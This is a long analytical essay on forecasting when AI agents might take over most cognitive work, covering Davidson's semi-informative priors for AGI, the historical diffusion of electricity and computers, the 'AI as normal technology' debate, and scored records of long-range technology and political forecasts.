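Seventy years of failure cut Laplace's yearly chance of AGI from 50% to 1.4%, but they hardly change the estimate of someone who started at 1 in 300. On this model, the long wait rules out great optimism but is only weak evidence that AGI is unlikely soon, though people often argue that it must be because researchers have tried for so long without success. A forecaster who puts the 20-year chance at 1% must have thought from the beginning that AGI would probably take well over a thousand years.

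So the forecast depends almost entirely on m, which Davidson estimates from four groups of cases. In the first, research fields with an ambitious but feasible goal, he lists 11 successes, which took a median of 75 years. Because this list leaves out failures, he prefers a more cautious 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to an m of 300. Notable mathematical conjectures, the group with the best data, have about a 1 in 170 chance of being solved in each further year. Inventions that transform work and society are rarer, and from them he infers a first-year chance below 1 in 130.

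Davidson uses the remaining group to check for absurd results. He supposes that scientists in 2020 were trying to build ten transformative technologies, and he expects, on average, less than half of one to arrive in a decade. Giving each a first-year chance above 1 in 100 would predict more arrivals than that. For AGI, he favours a first-year chance between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100. He calls all the arguments for this range fairly weak and accepts that others could reasonably differ from his numbers by a factor of three or more.

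### Counting effort instead of years

A year is a crude unit for a trial, since far more people work on AI now than in 1960. Davidson therefore also tries defining a trial as a 1% increase in the total research time ever put into AI, or as a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system so far. The faster either input grows, the more trials fit into a year.

To measure research time, he treats 4.3% a year as normal growth, because the effective number of researchers in the United States grew at that rate from 1930 to 2014. AI research has grown by about 11% a year, judging by the number of published papers, so each year of AI research counts as 2.5 normal years of trials. The past 70 years then count as 175, and the next 20 as 50. With m still at 300, the chance of AGI by the end of 2046 becomes 50/(300 + 175 + 50 − 1), or about 9.5%, compared with 5% in calendar years.

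To use computing power, Davidson also has to guess how much it matters compared with research. He treats five doublings of computing power as worth about one doubling of research time. He bases this on OpenAI's finding that better algorithms had cut the computing power needed for a given score on an image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years. That is about five and a half halvings, while total research time roughly doubled.

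His central estimates of the chance of AGI by 2036 are 4% when trials are measured in years, 8% in research time and 15% in computing power. The last is high partly because he gives half the weight to models that start counting much later than 1956 and so leave out most of the past failures. When he combines all three and allows a 10% chance that AGI is impossible, he gets 8% by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). By the same method, the combined estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6% once 2025 has passed without AGI.

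On the forum LessWrong, a commenter on *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, a visual guide from the research group Epoch AI, calls the whole approach useless. The commenter doubts that a "first trial" is a clear-cut event with a sensible probability, or that it has any bearing on later trials.

Davidson agrees that research is not really a series of independent attempts, but finds that more realistic models give similar answers. In one, AGI can require several separate achievements. With calendar years as trials and an m of 300, the chance by 2036 is 4.2% if AGI needs one achievement, 5.4% if it needs two, and 6.9% if it needs 100. The chance rises with the number of requirements because he fixes the chance of success in the first century at 25%. Many requirements make success in the early decades almost impossible, so more of that 25% falls later. This is a good defence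 of the model's shape, but the value of m still comes from loose analogies.

The imaginary person in isolation also knows nothing about what AI can do. In 2021, Davidson thought this made his near-term estimates too high, because the best systems were far from AGI. By late 2026, agents could complete many software tasks that take a skilled person a day, so the same omission may now make the estimates too low.

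### From invention to everyday use

If agents able to do most cognitive work existed tomorrow, the histories of steam power, electricity and computing might indicate how long the agents would take to spread. Economists class these three as general-purpose technologies because people can use them in many industries, keep improving them for decades and combine them with other inventions.

Electricity is the usual example of a delay between invention and economic effect. Inventors had light bulbs by 1879, and New York and London had generating stations by 1881. But in 1900 there was still little evidence that electricity was making business more efficient, according to History News Network's *It took decades for the economic impact of electricity to become clear*. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David used this delay to explain why computers had so far done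 little for productivity.

*General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity provided just over half of the power in American manufacturing in 1919 and nearly 80% in 1929. Manufacturing productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital, had grown by less than 1% a year for about three decades. Between 1919 and 1929 it grew by more than 5% a year, and growth sped up in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries.

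The delay had several causes. Owners had built their factories around a steam engine or water wheel, which turned long shafts that drove the machines. Scrapping a plant that still worked did not pay, so many owners just added electric motors, each turning one section of shafting. The larger gains came when every machine had its own motor. Builders could then leave out the heavy shafts, put the factory on a single floor and arrange the machines in the order of the work. A change in one department no longer stopped all the others.

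Electricity from regional utilities became much cheaper only after about 1914. When mass immigration from Europe ended, industrial workers' hourly pay, adjusted for inflation, rose to 50–70% above its level a decade earlier, which gave employers another reason to reorganise.

An office that gives an agent one employee's tasks and changes nothing else is a bit like a factory that attaches an electric motor to its old drive shafts, and it may gain little at first. But the working definition of an agentic phase depends on who does the work, not on whether output rises. The closest parallel is therefore electricity's share of factory power. By 1919, about 38 years after the first generating stations, that share had passed half, but the surge in productivity was only beginning.

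Countries that start later can move faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the decade its factories used electricity about as widely as American ones. British firms could adopt a mature technology without repeating all the American mistakes.

Economists have estimated adoption lags for other technologies, meaning the time between a technology's invention and its adoption in a particular country. They infer the lag from the shape of the country's later usage figures. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, found an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries. The 2008 version of the paper put the average at 47 years, with a standard deviation of 39, so the average is a poor guide to any single case. Differences between technologies accounted for about half of the variation, and newer technologies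 had shorter lags. This trend ran through all two centuries of data and began long before digital technology.

Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026), extended the work to 31 technologies, including recent digital ones, and found an average lag of 41 years. These are some of their estimates:

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 119 |
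| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

(Their abstract gives a lag of 15 years for the period after 2000, but the only two technologies in their data that date from after 2000 have lags of 7 and 2 years.)

Extending their fitted trend to a technology invented in 2024 gives a lag of about eight years. But part of the downward trend may come from how they chose the start dates. Counting from an earlier stage of development makes the lag longer, and they tend to count recent technologies from a later stage. They date 4G from its commercial launch in Norway, but solar power from a laboratory's first silicon cell in 1954, which gives solar a lag of 56 years. They date the electric car from a 1973 General Motors prototype, although people could buy electric cars in the 1890s. The figures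 for mobile networks also count people who are within reach of a signal but never use it.

A technology can also be adopted long before it is widely used or raises productivity. Electricity had "arrived" in the United States decades before it powered most factories. Computers followed a similar path. In 1979, computing and office machinery provided at most 1.5% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment. By 1992 the share was 18.4%, yet productivity growth had fallen to historic lows. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003) found that the slowdown was worse in the computer era than in the age of electrification. American productivity growth didn't pick up until the mid-1990s, nearly half a century after the first stored-program computers.

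David and Wright warn against predicting the future from such parallels. In their view, the history of electricity showed that it was too early to be disappointed in computers, but it could not show whether or when productivity would surge, because that depended on decisions businesses and governments had yet to make.

### Is AI a normal technology?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI to electricity and expect its effects to be profound but to take decades. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that the effects will be gradual even if capabilities keep advancing rapidly.

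They divide the path from laboratory to society into four stages, each with its own speed limit. The slides for a talk on the essay, Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, give an example of each. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model. A company turns it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters use it to create simple apps. Finally, people and institutions adapt, perhaps until software is so easy to make that everyone has custom versions.

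Adaptation is the hardest stage to speed up, since it may require new laws or agreement among many organisations. Narayanan and Kapoor point to air traffic control, which still relies on mid-20th-century technology although the drawbacks of keeping it are obvious. Prospect magazine describes two of their other examples. AI tools that hospitals tried for predicting conditions such as sepsis often failed in real use. Self-driving cars took much longer than their makers expected because so many unusual situations arise on roads.

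One reply is that agents can do part of the work of adoption themselves. An agent can connect software systems, move a company's records into a new format, write the instructions and answer employees' questions, whereas an electric motor could not redesign a factory. The time saved depends on how much of the delay comes from work that agents can do. If agents could do the work behind half of electricity's 38-year delay ten times as fast, that half would shrink from 19 years to about two, and the total to about 21. The other half would still take 19 years, however fast the agents were. If agents could speed up 90% of the delay by the same factor, the total would fall to about seven years.

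Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably choose a number much nearer the first. They argue that many limits on AI lie outside the systems and should stay there, so better technical design cannot remove them. For example, a regulator may take just as long to approve a tool even if an agent fills in the forms well. But much cognitive work doesn't need such approval, and new firms don't have to rebuild an old organisation. Their argument seems strong for hospitals and courts but weaker for software and marketing.

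Similar differences affect how fast the systems themselves improve. Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* contrasts Waymo's self-driving cars with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself. Waymo had spent 20 years on development, with field trials at each stage, and still did not offer rides on freeways or in snow when the post appeared. AlphaZero surpassed the best human players after three hours of training. Cognitive work includes both kinds of task. An agent can test a program thousands of times a day, but may have to wait a year to learn whether its business plan worked.

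For a forecaster, the main weakness of the normal-technology view is that it gives no dates. Narayanan and Kapoor expect 2027 to look "pretty much like the world in 2025". They decline to describe 2035 or 2045 because they think that so much depends on human choices and that detailed scenarios make sense only within a rival view of AI. This is defensible, but it makes their forecast of "decades" very hard to test.

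### The reference class problem

The blog post *AI is Not Normal Technology*, by oliviahelens, accepts that the effects of AI may arrive gradually at first, but argues that this does not put AI in the same class as past technologies. A version of the post on LessWrong suggests that AI may change what it means to be human more than any earlier technology did. If so, the history of electricity would be a poor guide to AI's later stages, even if it matched the first few years well.

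This dispute is an example of the reference class problem. Any case belongs to many classes, and each may have a different base rate. An insurer assessing a smoker who runs marathons, with records for smokers and for marathon runners but none for people who are both, has to decide which records to start from. AI is a research goal, a general-purpose technology, a kind of software and perhaps the start of a new growth mode, and no class of past cases combines all of these.

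The table lists the main comparisons, including those based on growth and milestones. The dates for the spread of agents are measured from 2024, when agent products became common.

| Comparison | What it predicts | Date, or chance by the end of 2046 |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of Hanson's growth modes | A jump in economic growth | 2018 (80% interval: 1860s to 2170s) |
| Roodman's accelerating output | Infinite output in the model | Median of 2047 |
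| Lists of milestones | A sharp acceleration of change | 2004, 2006 or 2029 |
| Two transitions in 10,000 years | Another growth transition | 0.4% |
| Two transitions in 27 doublings of output | Another growth transition | 8% |
| Laplace's rule | AGI | 22% |
| Mathematical conjectures (m = 170) | AGI | 8% |
| Ambitious research fields (m = 300) | AGI | 5% |
| The same, counting research time | AGI | 9.5% |
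| Electricity in American factories | Agents do half of the work | 2062 |
| Average adoption lag of 45 years | Agents reach the average country | 2069 |
| Trend in adoption lags | Agents reach the average country | 2032 |

Even a single class can give very different answers, as the two rows on growth transitions show. The date implied by the electricity comparison depends on the year we count from. If we count from the Dartmouth workshop instead of 2024, agents should have been doing half of the work in 1994.

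Averaging the whole table would also be a mistake, because its rows concern different events. The rows on AGI concern when a capability will exist, and the rows on diffusion concern how long people will take to use it. These delays come one after the other, so it makes more sense to add them. If employers need ten years to hand over most cognitive work once AGI exists, an agentic phase by the end of 2046 requires AGI by the end of 2036. The chance of that is 10/(300 + 70 + 10 − 1), or 2.6%, when m is 300, and 5.6% when m is 100. With a 38-year delay like electricity's, an agentic phase could not begin by 2046.

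The sum overestimates the wait in one respect, because agents could do more than half of a society's cognitive work without being able to do virtually all of it. The handover could therefore be well under way before AGI arrives.

### Ways to combine comparisons

Averaging is more reasonable when the estimates are of the same event. The estimates for m = 2, 100 and 300 have a simple average of about 13%. But a simple average gives Laplace's rule (m = 2) the same weight as the others, even though the rule implied a 91% chance of AGI in the first decade. A forecaster should give less weight to a model with such a bad prediction.

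Davidson does this by updating the weights. With an m of 2, the chance of getting through 70 years without AGI was 1/71, or 1.4%. It was 59% with an m of 100 and 81% with an m of 300. If the three models had equal weights in 1956, their weights now should be proportional to those chances, or about 1%, 42% and 57%. The weighted average for the next 20 years is then 7.6%, instead of the 13% that equal weights would give.

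Even if the weights are updated, the forecaster still has to choose which models to include. A sceptic could add several with an m in the thousands, and 70 years without AGI would barely count against them. Adding near-copies of a favourite comparison also moves the average towards it, even though the copies provide little independent evidence.

Another remedy is to weight each class by its similarity to the case in question. Davidson does this informally, ranking ambitious research fields as the most informative of his four classes and mathematical conjectures as the least. This seems sensible, but the class he trusts least has the best data, and people can disagree about similarity for the same reasons they disagree about the forecast. Narayanan and Kapoor would give electricity a large weight because they think institutions set the pace, while someone who expects agents to do much of the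 adopting would give it a small one.

Using the base rate only as a starting point, as Davidson intended, is more promising. Suppose that forecasters start from 5%, 11% and 22% for AGI by the end of 2046, and then see evidence that is ten times as likely if AGI will arrive by then as if it won't. The odds for the lowest forecast rise from about 1:18 to 10:18, which is a probability of 35%, and the other two forecasts rise to 54% and 74%. If the evidence were a hundred times as likely, the three would reach 84%, 92% and 97%. Strong evidence would therefore make the choice of reference class much less important, although the forecasters would have to agree on how strong it was.

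A forecaster can also ask which comparisons would have worked in the past. Davidson suggested collecting the technologies that people in 1920 expected to be important in the 20th century and checking whether his method would have given well-calibrated probabilities for them. He left that test for future research.

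## How accurate have long-range technology forecasts been?

Davidson's proposed test would start from what people expected in 1920. Most collections of forecasts that researchers have scored are more recent, and few of the forecasters gave probabilities. The scores also depend heavily on who assigns them and what rule they use, so the details of each study matter more than its overall accuracy figure.

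### The 1964 Delphi study

RAND, an American research institute, ran one of the earliest systematic exercises in long-range forecasting. In *Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study*, Gordon and Helmer (1964) used the Delphi method, in which experts answer a series of questionnaires separately and see a summary of one another's answers between rounds. Gordon and Helmer wanted to pool expert opinion without the pressure of a persuasive speaker or a visible majority in a meeting.

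They approached about 150 people, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Roughly half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. Six panels covered scientific breakthroughs, population, automation, space, the prevention of war, and future weapons. Each panel received four questionnaires about two months apart, and on average 14 or 15 of its members returned each one.

The science panel first listed inventions that its members thought were urgently needed and feasible within 50 years. Gordon and Helmer reduced the list to 49 items. In the next round, each member divided 100% probability among a series of future periods for every item, which gave the year by which they thought it had an even chance of happening. Gordon and Helmer reported the median of those years and the quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the answers. In the remaining rounds, they told the panel where it broadly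 agreed, asked dissenters for their reasons, shared those reasons with the panel and asked for new dates.

Opinions converged. For a typical question that Gordon and Helmer asked twice, the gap between the quartiles shrank to about five-eighths of its original size. But some dates moved a long way. Within a few months, the median for widespread use of drugs that change personality went from 2050 to 2000 and then to 1983. Gordon and Helmer had reworded the question in the meantime, and they admitted that many, perhaps most, of their questions were ambiguous.

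The automation panel's forecasts are the most relevant to an agentic phase. Gordon and Helmer listed the items in order of median date, so the ranges in this table come from the dated items on either side.

| Forecast | Median date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Direct links let stores check credit and record transactions with banks | 1974–1979 | Roughly right |
| Automation of office work and services displaces 25% of the workforce | 1974–1979 | Office employment kept growing |
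| Automatic translators produce correct grammar | 1974–1979 | Common only in the 2010s |
| Robots widely collect refuse, do housework and inspect sewers | 1979–1990 | Not by 1990 |
| A machine understands standard IQ tests and scores above 150 | 1990 | No machine could take such a test before the language models of the early 2020s |

The forecast about office work closely resembles what people now expect of agents. Almost everyone on the panel thought unemployment from automation would be a very serious problem, and a third expected social upheaval.

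The IQ item was originally "computing machines becoming the most significant intelligence on earth", and at least a quarter of the panel answered "never". Gordon and Helmer replaced it with the IQ test, for which the median forecast was 1995 and the quartiles were 1985 and 2025. They then explained that "understanding" meant the ability to answer questions printed in English, possibly with diagrams. The median moved to 1990 and the quartiles to 1984 and 2000. This last round of discussion and clarification made the forecast less accurate, because it narrowed the panel's range to exclude the early 2020s.

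Respondents also gave dates by which they were 90% confident a development would have happened, which were typically 1.8 times as far away as the even-chance dates. If that ratio held for the IQ machine, the panel was 90% confident of seeing it by about 2011.

Other panels had mixed results. The space panel predicted the first crewed moon landing between 1968 and 1970, and it took place in 1969. But the combined forecasts also included a permanent moon base and crewed flights past Mars and Venus by 1984, and people on Mars by 2000. The population panel expected about 5.1 billion people in 2000, well below the figure from simple extrapolation, but the actual population was about 6.1 billion.

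In a short retrospective for RAND, *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, Bauman (2020) counts automatic translators, artificial organs and oral contraception among the predictions that came true. Automatic translators arrived about 40 years late, though, so that prediction was right only if the date is ignored. Forecasters of an agentic phase are usually trying to get the date right.

RAND also published a harsh critique of its own Delphi method. Hundreds of Delphi studies had appeared, but almost nobody had examined the method critically. Sackman reviewed about 150 Delphi studies in *Delphi Assessment* (1974) and compared the method with professional standards for questionnaires and experiments. He argued that experts and laypeople often gave indistinguishable answers, that panellists made snap judgements on complex issues, and that feedback produced conformity rather than real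 agreement. He wanted companies and governments to stop using Delphi until experiments had shown that it worked.

Sackman conceded that he had not proved most Delphi results wrong. Gordon and Helmer argued in their defence that planners have to guess about the distant future anyway, and that unaided guesses have the same faults. That is a fair reason to prefer a questionnaire to nothing, but it doesn't mean that experts who agree are likely to be right. The IQ item is a good example of Sackman's complaint.

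### One hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists 100 technical innovations they considered very likely before the end of the century. In 2002 Richard Albright asked eight experts to rate each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that had come true to a baffling one. He counted a forecast as accurate if the innovation had arrived and its average rating was at least "good".

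About 45% of the forecasts passed. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) reports that the pass rate was about 80% for computers and communication and below about 50% in every other field. The best-rated forecasts included cheap worldwide communication and pervasive business use of computers. Human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining were among the worst.

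The 80% figure should probably not be applied to AI forecasts, because the successful computing forecasts mostly concerned the spread and falling price of machines that already existed in some form. The 1964 panel's IQ machine required an ability that no computer had and nobody knew how to provide.

Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, accepted Albright's scores and asked how confident Kahn and Wiener had been. Kahn and Wiener wrote that one could find a responsible opinion supporting the "great likelihood" of each innovation, and that they would probably agree with 90–95% of these estimates. This could mean that they expected 90 or more of the 100 innovations to happen, or only that they thought most of them likely.

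Muehlhauser prefers the bolder reading because of a second list in the book, which contains 25 "less likely" possibilities. Kahn and Wiener called these even-money bets, give or take a factor of five, which means odds between 1:5 and 5:1, or probabilities between 17% and 83%. If all 100 items on the main list were more likely than every item on this one, each must have had a probability above 83%.

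On that reading, Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. If they gave each innovation a 90% chance and 45 of the 100 came true, their average Brier score (lower is better) was 0.45 × 0.01 + 0.55 × 0.81, or 0.45. Answering 50% to everything would have scored 0.25. Untrained people who say they are 90% sure of an answer to a fairly hard general-knowledge question are right 70–80% of the time, so they are much better calibrated than Kahn and Wiener were.

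However, their book says that it doesn't try to predict any particular aspect of the future. Many of the items, such as new techniques for keeping fit, are vague, and the judges disagreed widely about how many had happened. Nobody asked other experts in 1967 how likely the same 100 innovations were, so there is no way to tell whether 45 was a good score for that list.

### Hit rates and horizons

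Fye and colleagues (2013) compared nine attributes of technology forecasts and found that only the forecasting method and the time horizon made a statistically significant difference to accuracy. Quantitative methods such as extending a trend did better than qualitative ones. Expert opinion was better for predicting whether an event would happen, while quantitative methods were better for predicting when.

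Fye and colleagues counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast's horizon either side of the predicted year. For a forecast made in 1990 about 2010, the event had to happen between 2004 and 2016. According to Kott and Perconti, about 38–39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of those for 11 years or more. These figures understate the drop in accuracy, because the rule gives longer forecasts a wider window. Fye and colleagues also excluded horizons above 20 years as outliers, so the 14% doesn't cover forecasts as long as many of those about AI.

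Mullins described the data behind this work at length in 2012. Muehlhauser later commissioned a follow-up on long-range forecasts for Open Philanthropy, and Mullins produced it in 2018. Muehlhauser found the results hard to learn from and was unconvinced by the "null models" in both studies, which estimate how well random guesses would have done.

Kott and Perconti reached a much more favourable conclusion about longer-range forecasts. They took 81 forecasts of technology around 2020 from five works of the 1990s, one of which was a military adventure novel by an army intelligence officer. Ten senior scientists employed by the US Army judged whether each technology existed, giving partial credit for those that partly did. Kott and Perconti describe the overall accuracy as quite high. They also found that accuracy differed greatly between forecasts of technologies for gathering and processing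 information and forecasts of technologies with physical effects.

Kott and Perconti used a more lenient rule than Fye and colleagues. They counted a forecast as a success if, by 2020, anyone in the world had tested a working system, offered it for sale or used it experimentally. A forecast therefore succeeded even if the technology had already arrived in 2005, whereas it would have been a miss under a rule based on the predicted year. Kott and Perconti also left out statements that were too vague to judge and removed the hedges from cautious forecasts, so "It is possible, if research succeeds, that X will be available" became "X will be available".

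These choices make sense for an army that wants to know what an enemy might be able to build. But they would count a forecast of a robot as correct if one country had tested the robot, even if no country had bought it. The working definition of an agentic phase depends on widespread use, so high accuracy by Kott and Perconti's rule is only weak evidence that forecasts of widespread use are accurate.

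They also mention a small study with a 30-year horizon. In 1981 the forecasters described 18 possible developments in mental health care and predicted that nine would occur and nine would not. By 2011, 13 of the 18 predictions (72%) had proved right. Tossing a coin for each development would do at least that well about 5% of the time, so the forecasts were probably better than luck, but not by a large margin.

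### Scoring individual futurists

Another approach is to score the past predictions of well-known people. Karnofsky (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, describes asking the consultancy Arb Research to do this for three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He chose them because they had thought about developments somewhat like AI and had not become famous for being right. In *Scoring the Big 3's predictive performance*, Leech (2022) concluded for Arb that the writers "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky also thought the record looked fine.

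The programmer Dan Luu reached nearly the opposite conclusion in the same year. He started from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists, and everyone he could score did badly. Ray Kurzweil, whose milestones and singularity date came up earlier, was right 7% of the time, the physicist Michio Kaku 3%, and Patrick Dixon, the best of the group, 10%.

The entrepreneur Peter Diamandis wrote that 115 of Kurzweil's 147 predictions had proved correct and another 12 were "essentially correct", a total of 86%. Luu looked up the list that Diamandis had cited and arrived at his 7%. The two scores for the same list differ by a factor of 12, far more than the difference between good and bad forecasters in most studies.

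One of Luu's examples makes his lower figure easier to believe. In 2001 Kurzweil expected life expectancy to be rising by more than a year every year within ten years. He believed it was already rising by almost half a year annually, but the real gain was about 0.3 years worldwide and 0.2 in the United States. By 2016 he had moved the date to 2029, 18 years later than his original deadline.

Luu thinks poor forecasters apply one big idea, such as exponential growth, to everything and rarely examine their past mistakes, while better ones have deep knowledge of a particular field. This fits Tetlock's research, but Luu's evidence is weak because he chose the successful forecasters from memory. One of them, the economist Bryan Caplan, scored 100%, largely by betting against other people's bold predictions. Getting all of these cautious predictions right may require less foresight than getting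 half right about the software industry, as the programmer Steve Yegge did.

Luu and Arb disagree less than they seem to, because they scored different people and neither had a standard for how often a thoughtful person of the time would have been right. Without that standard, a record of one correct prediction in three could be called "fine" or "bad".

### Twenty-five years of stated probabilities

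The study that best avoids these problems is about politics rather than technology. In 1988 and 1997, the psychologist Philip Tetlock asked forecasters for probabilities over 5, 10 and 25 years, and the last of those periods ended in 2022. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) reports the results.

Tetlock and colleagues compared specialists, who had a professional background in the subject, with well-educated generalists. In 1988, 13 forecasters, including four specialists in nuclear proliferation, estimated how likely various countries were to declare themselves nuclear powers and back the declaration with a test. In 1997, 34 forecasters made the same kind of estimate and also estimated how likely various borders were to change through secession, force or negotiation. Eleven of them were specialists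 in nuclear proliferation and nine were specialists in borders.

They chose these subjects to give forecasters a fair chance. Nuclear status and borders change slowly, and the questions covered only places where change was plausible, so none asked about Iceland building a bomb. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and North Korea did in 2006. Because the forecasters considered Pakistan and North Korea in both years, these three countries accounted for five changes in 42 questions over 25 years, or 12%. On borders, there were nine changes in 40 questions, or 23%.

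The table gives average Brier scores, where lower is better. "No change" means forecasting 0% for every question. "Base rate" means forecasting the same probability for every question, equal to how often such changes actually occurred, which nobody could have known in advance.

| Subject and horizon | No change | Base rate | Generalists | Specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
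| Nuclear, 10 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nuclear, 25 years | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |

On proliferation, specialists clearly did better than generalists over 10 and 25 years. Over 25 years, specialists gave an average probability of 72% to changes that happened and 9% to changes that did not, compared with 52% and 13% for generalists. When specialists gave a change a probability above 50%, it failed to happen 23% of the time, compared with 45% for generalists. On borders, the two groups did not differ significantly in accuracy.

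Errors grew with the horizon in both subjects. In Tetlock and colleagues' statistical model, each additional year raised the Brier score by 0.002 on proliferation and by 0.005 on borders.

Part of this is unavoidable, because more countries change in 25 years than in five, which makes the questions harder. The base-rate column shows roughly how much. Proliferation specialists' error was about a third of the base rate's at ten years and half of it at 25, so they still had considerable skill at the longest horizon. On borders, forecasters' error was about two-thirds of the base rate's at five and ten years but about seven-eighths of it at 25, so they had lost most of their advantage.

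Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the specialists knew which facts mattered. The risk that a country will acquire nuclear weapons depends largely on whether it has an active weapons programme, whether it believes its existence is under threat, and whether allies, sanctions or aid could persuade it to stop. One forecaster wrote in 1997 that India and Pakistan were on the verge of declaring themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. North Korea carried out its first test nine years later. Political scientists have less firm knowledge of when borders change.

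The result is still fragile because only three countries account for all the nuclear changes, and the main statistical comparison treats the 5-, 10- and 25-year answers about a country as separate observations. Forecasters spent about a minute on each country. They could answer only in steps of ten percentage points, so 65% of their answers were zero. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge these problems and call the study a way to start a conversation.

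They also tested whether forecasts for different periods were consistent. If a change has a 20% chance of happening within five years and the risk stays constant, it has a 36% chance within 10 years and a 67% chance within 25. Most forecasters who gave a five-year probability of 10% or higher raised their later estimates too little. Proliferation specialists came closest to the correct pattern. A forecaster who made the same mistake about an agentic phase would give inconsistent probabilities for 2030 and 2050.

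In 1997 the forecasters also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years. Proliferation specialists put it at 5% on average and generalists at 13%. Nobody used one, so the specialists scored better. If someone had, the specialists would have scored 0.85 and the generalists 0.73, where lower is better. People who consider an event unlikely will have the better record every year until it happens. The same would be true of forecasts of an agentic phase, which would be unprecedented.

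The forecasters had important advantages over anyone trying to date an agentic phase. They knew which countries had tried to build a bomb, roughly what building one required and how often countries had succeeded. The study shows that people can sometimes predict slow changes 25 years ahead when they understand the causes, but it gives much less reason to trust a forecast about a technology whose requirements are still unknown.

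### Seven obstacles

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at past forecasts to learn how much Open Philanthropy should trust its own. He concluded that he could learn little from the past forecasts, and gave seven reasons.

Many forecasts are too imprecise to judge. The 1964 RAND panel expected "a central data storage facility with wide access" to be in use between 1971 and 1991. The internet grew steadily from the late 1960s, so the forecast came true in different decades depending on whether "wide" means thousands of people, millions or billions. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that the air would contain 380 parts per million of carbon dioxide by 2000 is easy to check against the measured figure of about 370.

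Even a precise forecast can be hard to check if nobody collected the right data. One forecast from 1967 was that the United States would have about 232 million people aged 14 and older by 2000. Mullins found two sources for the actual number, but they disagreed substantially, and one counted only people aged 15 and older.

Forecasters also rarely give their confidence as a number. They either leave it out or use words such as "likely" or Kahn and Wiener's "great likelihood", which mean different things to different people. Suppose two people each make 100 predictions and each get 50 right. If one gave every prediction a 50% chance and the other gave every prediction a 90% chance, they would have the same hit rate, but their Brier scores, where lower is better, would be 0.25 and 0.41.

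A hit rate also means little without a baseline, because anyone can raise it by choosing easy questions, such as Muehlhauser's example of whether the world will have more than five billion people in ten years. Hit rates can mislead even when everyone answers the same questions. In the study by Tetlock and colleagues, if we count a proliferation forecast as right when it was on the correct side of 50%, specialists were right 96% of the time and generalists 94%. Someone who always predicted no change would have been right 92% of the time. All three hit rates are high and close together, but the specialists' average Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.03, the generalists' was 0.06 and the no-change score was 0.08.

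Another obstacle is that forecasters often had little reason to try hard. As far as Muehlhauser could tell, nobody connected with the most prominent long-range studies ever checked their forecasts. Bauman's article for RAND appeared after Muehlhauser wrote this, in 2020, 56 years after the Delphi study. Few exercises were tournaments, in which several people answer the same questions and compete for the best score.

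It is also hard to tell why some forecasts did better than others. Fye and colleagues found that quantitative methods were more accurate than qualitative ones, but people who extend trends tend to choose subjects with smooth trends, such as the price of computing, so their questions may have been easier. To tell whether the methods or the questions made the difference, researchers would have to assign methods to forecasters at random and give everyone the same questions.

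Finally, past forecasts may differ too much from the ones people want to make now. Tetlock's Good Judgment Project, which trained forecasters and ran large tournaments, mostly asked about events one to six months away. His earlier studies asked about longer periods, but many of the questions concerned elections, economic growth and military spending. Forecasters today also know the results of that research, and some have practised calibration, so they might do better than the people Tetlock studied. The 1964 question about office work, which the experts got wrong, is probably the one in these collections that most resembles the question of when an agentic phase will arrive.

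## How accurate have forecasts about AI been?

The best-known early predictions about AI were too optimistic, but since 2022 forecasters have more often underestimated than overestimated how quickly AI would improve. They have both overestimated and underestimated its effects on society. The recent record therefore mostly doesn't fit the common claim that AI researchers have always been too optimistic.

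### The early predictions

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, who had written some of the first AI programs, predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. IBM's Deep Blue beat the champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. In 1996 a program called EQP proved the Robbins conjecture, which mathematicians had failed to prove for about 60 years. Both achievements took about four times as long as Simon and Newell had predicted.

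Simon went further in 1965 and wrote that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That is roughly what people now mean by AGI, and no such machine existed in 1985. Multiplying his 20 years by the same factor of four gives 2045, close to many current forecasts, but two forecasts that missed their dates are too few to calculate a correction factor.

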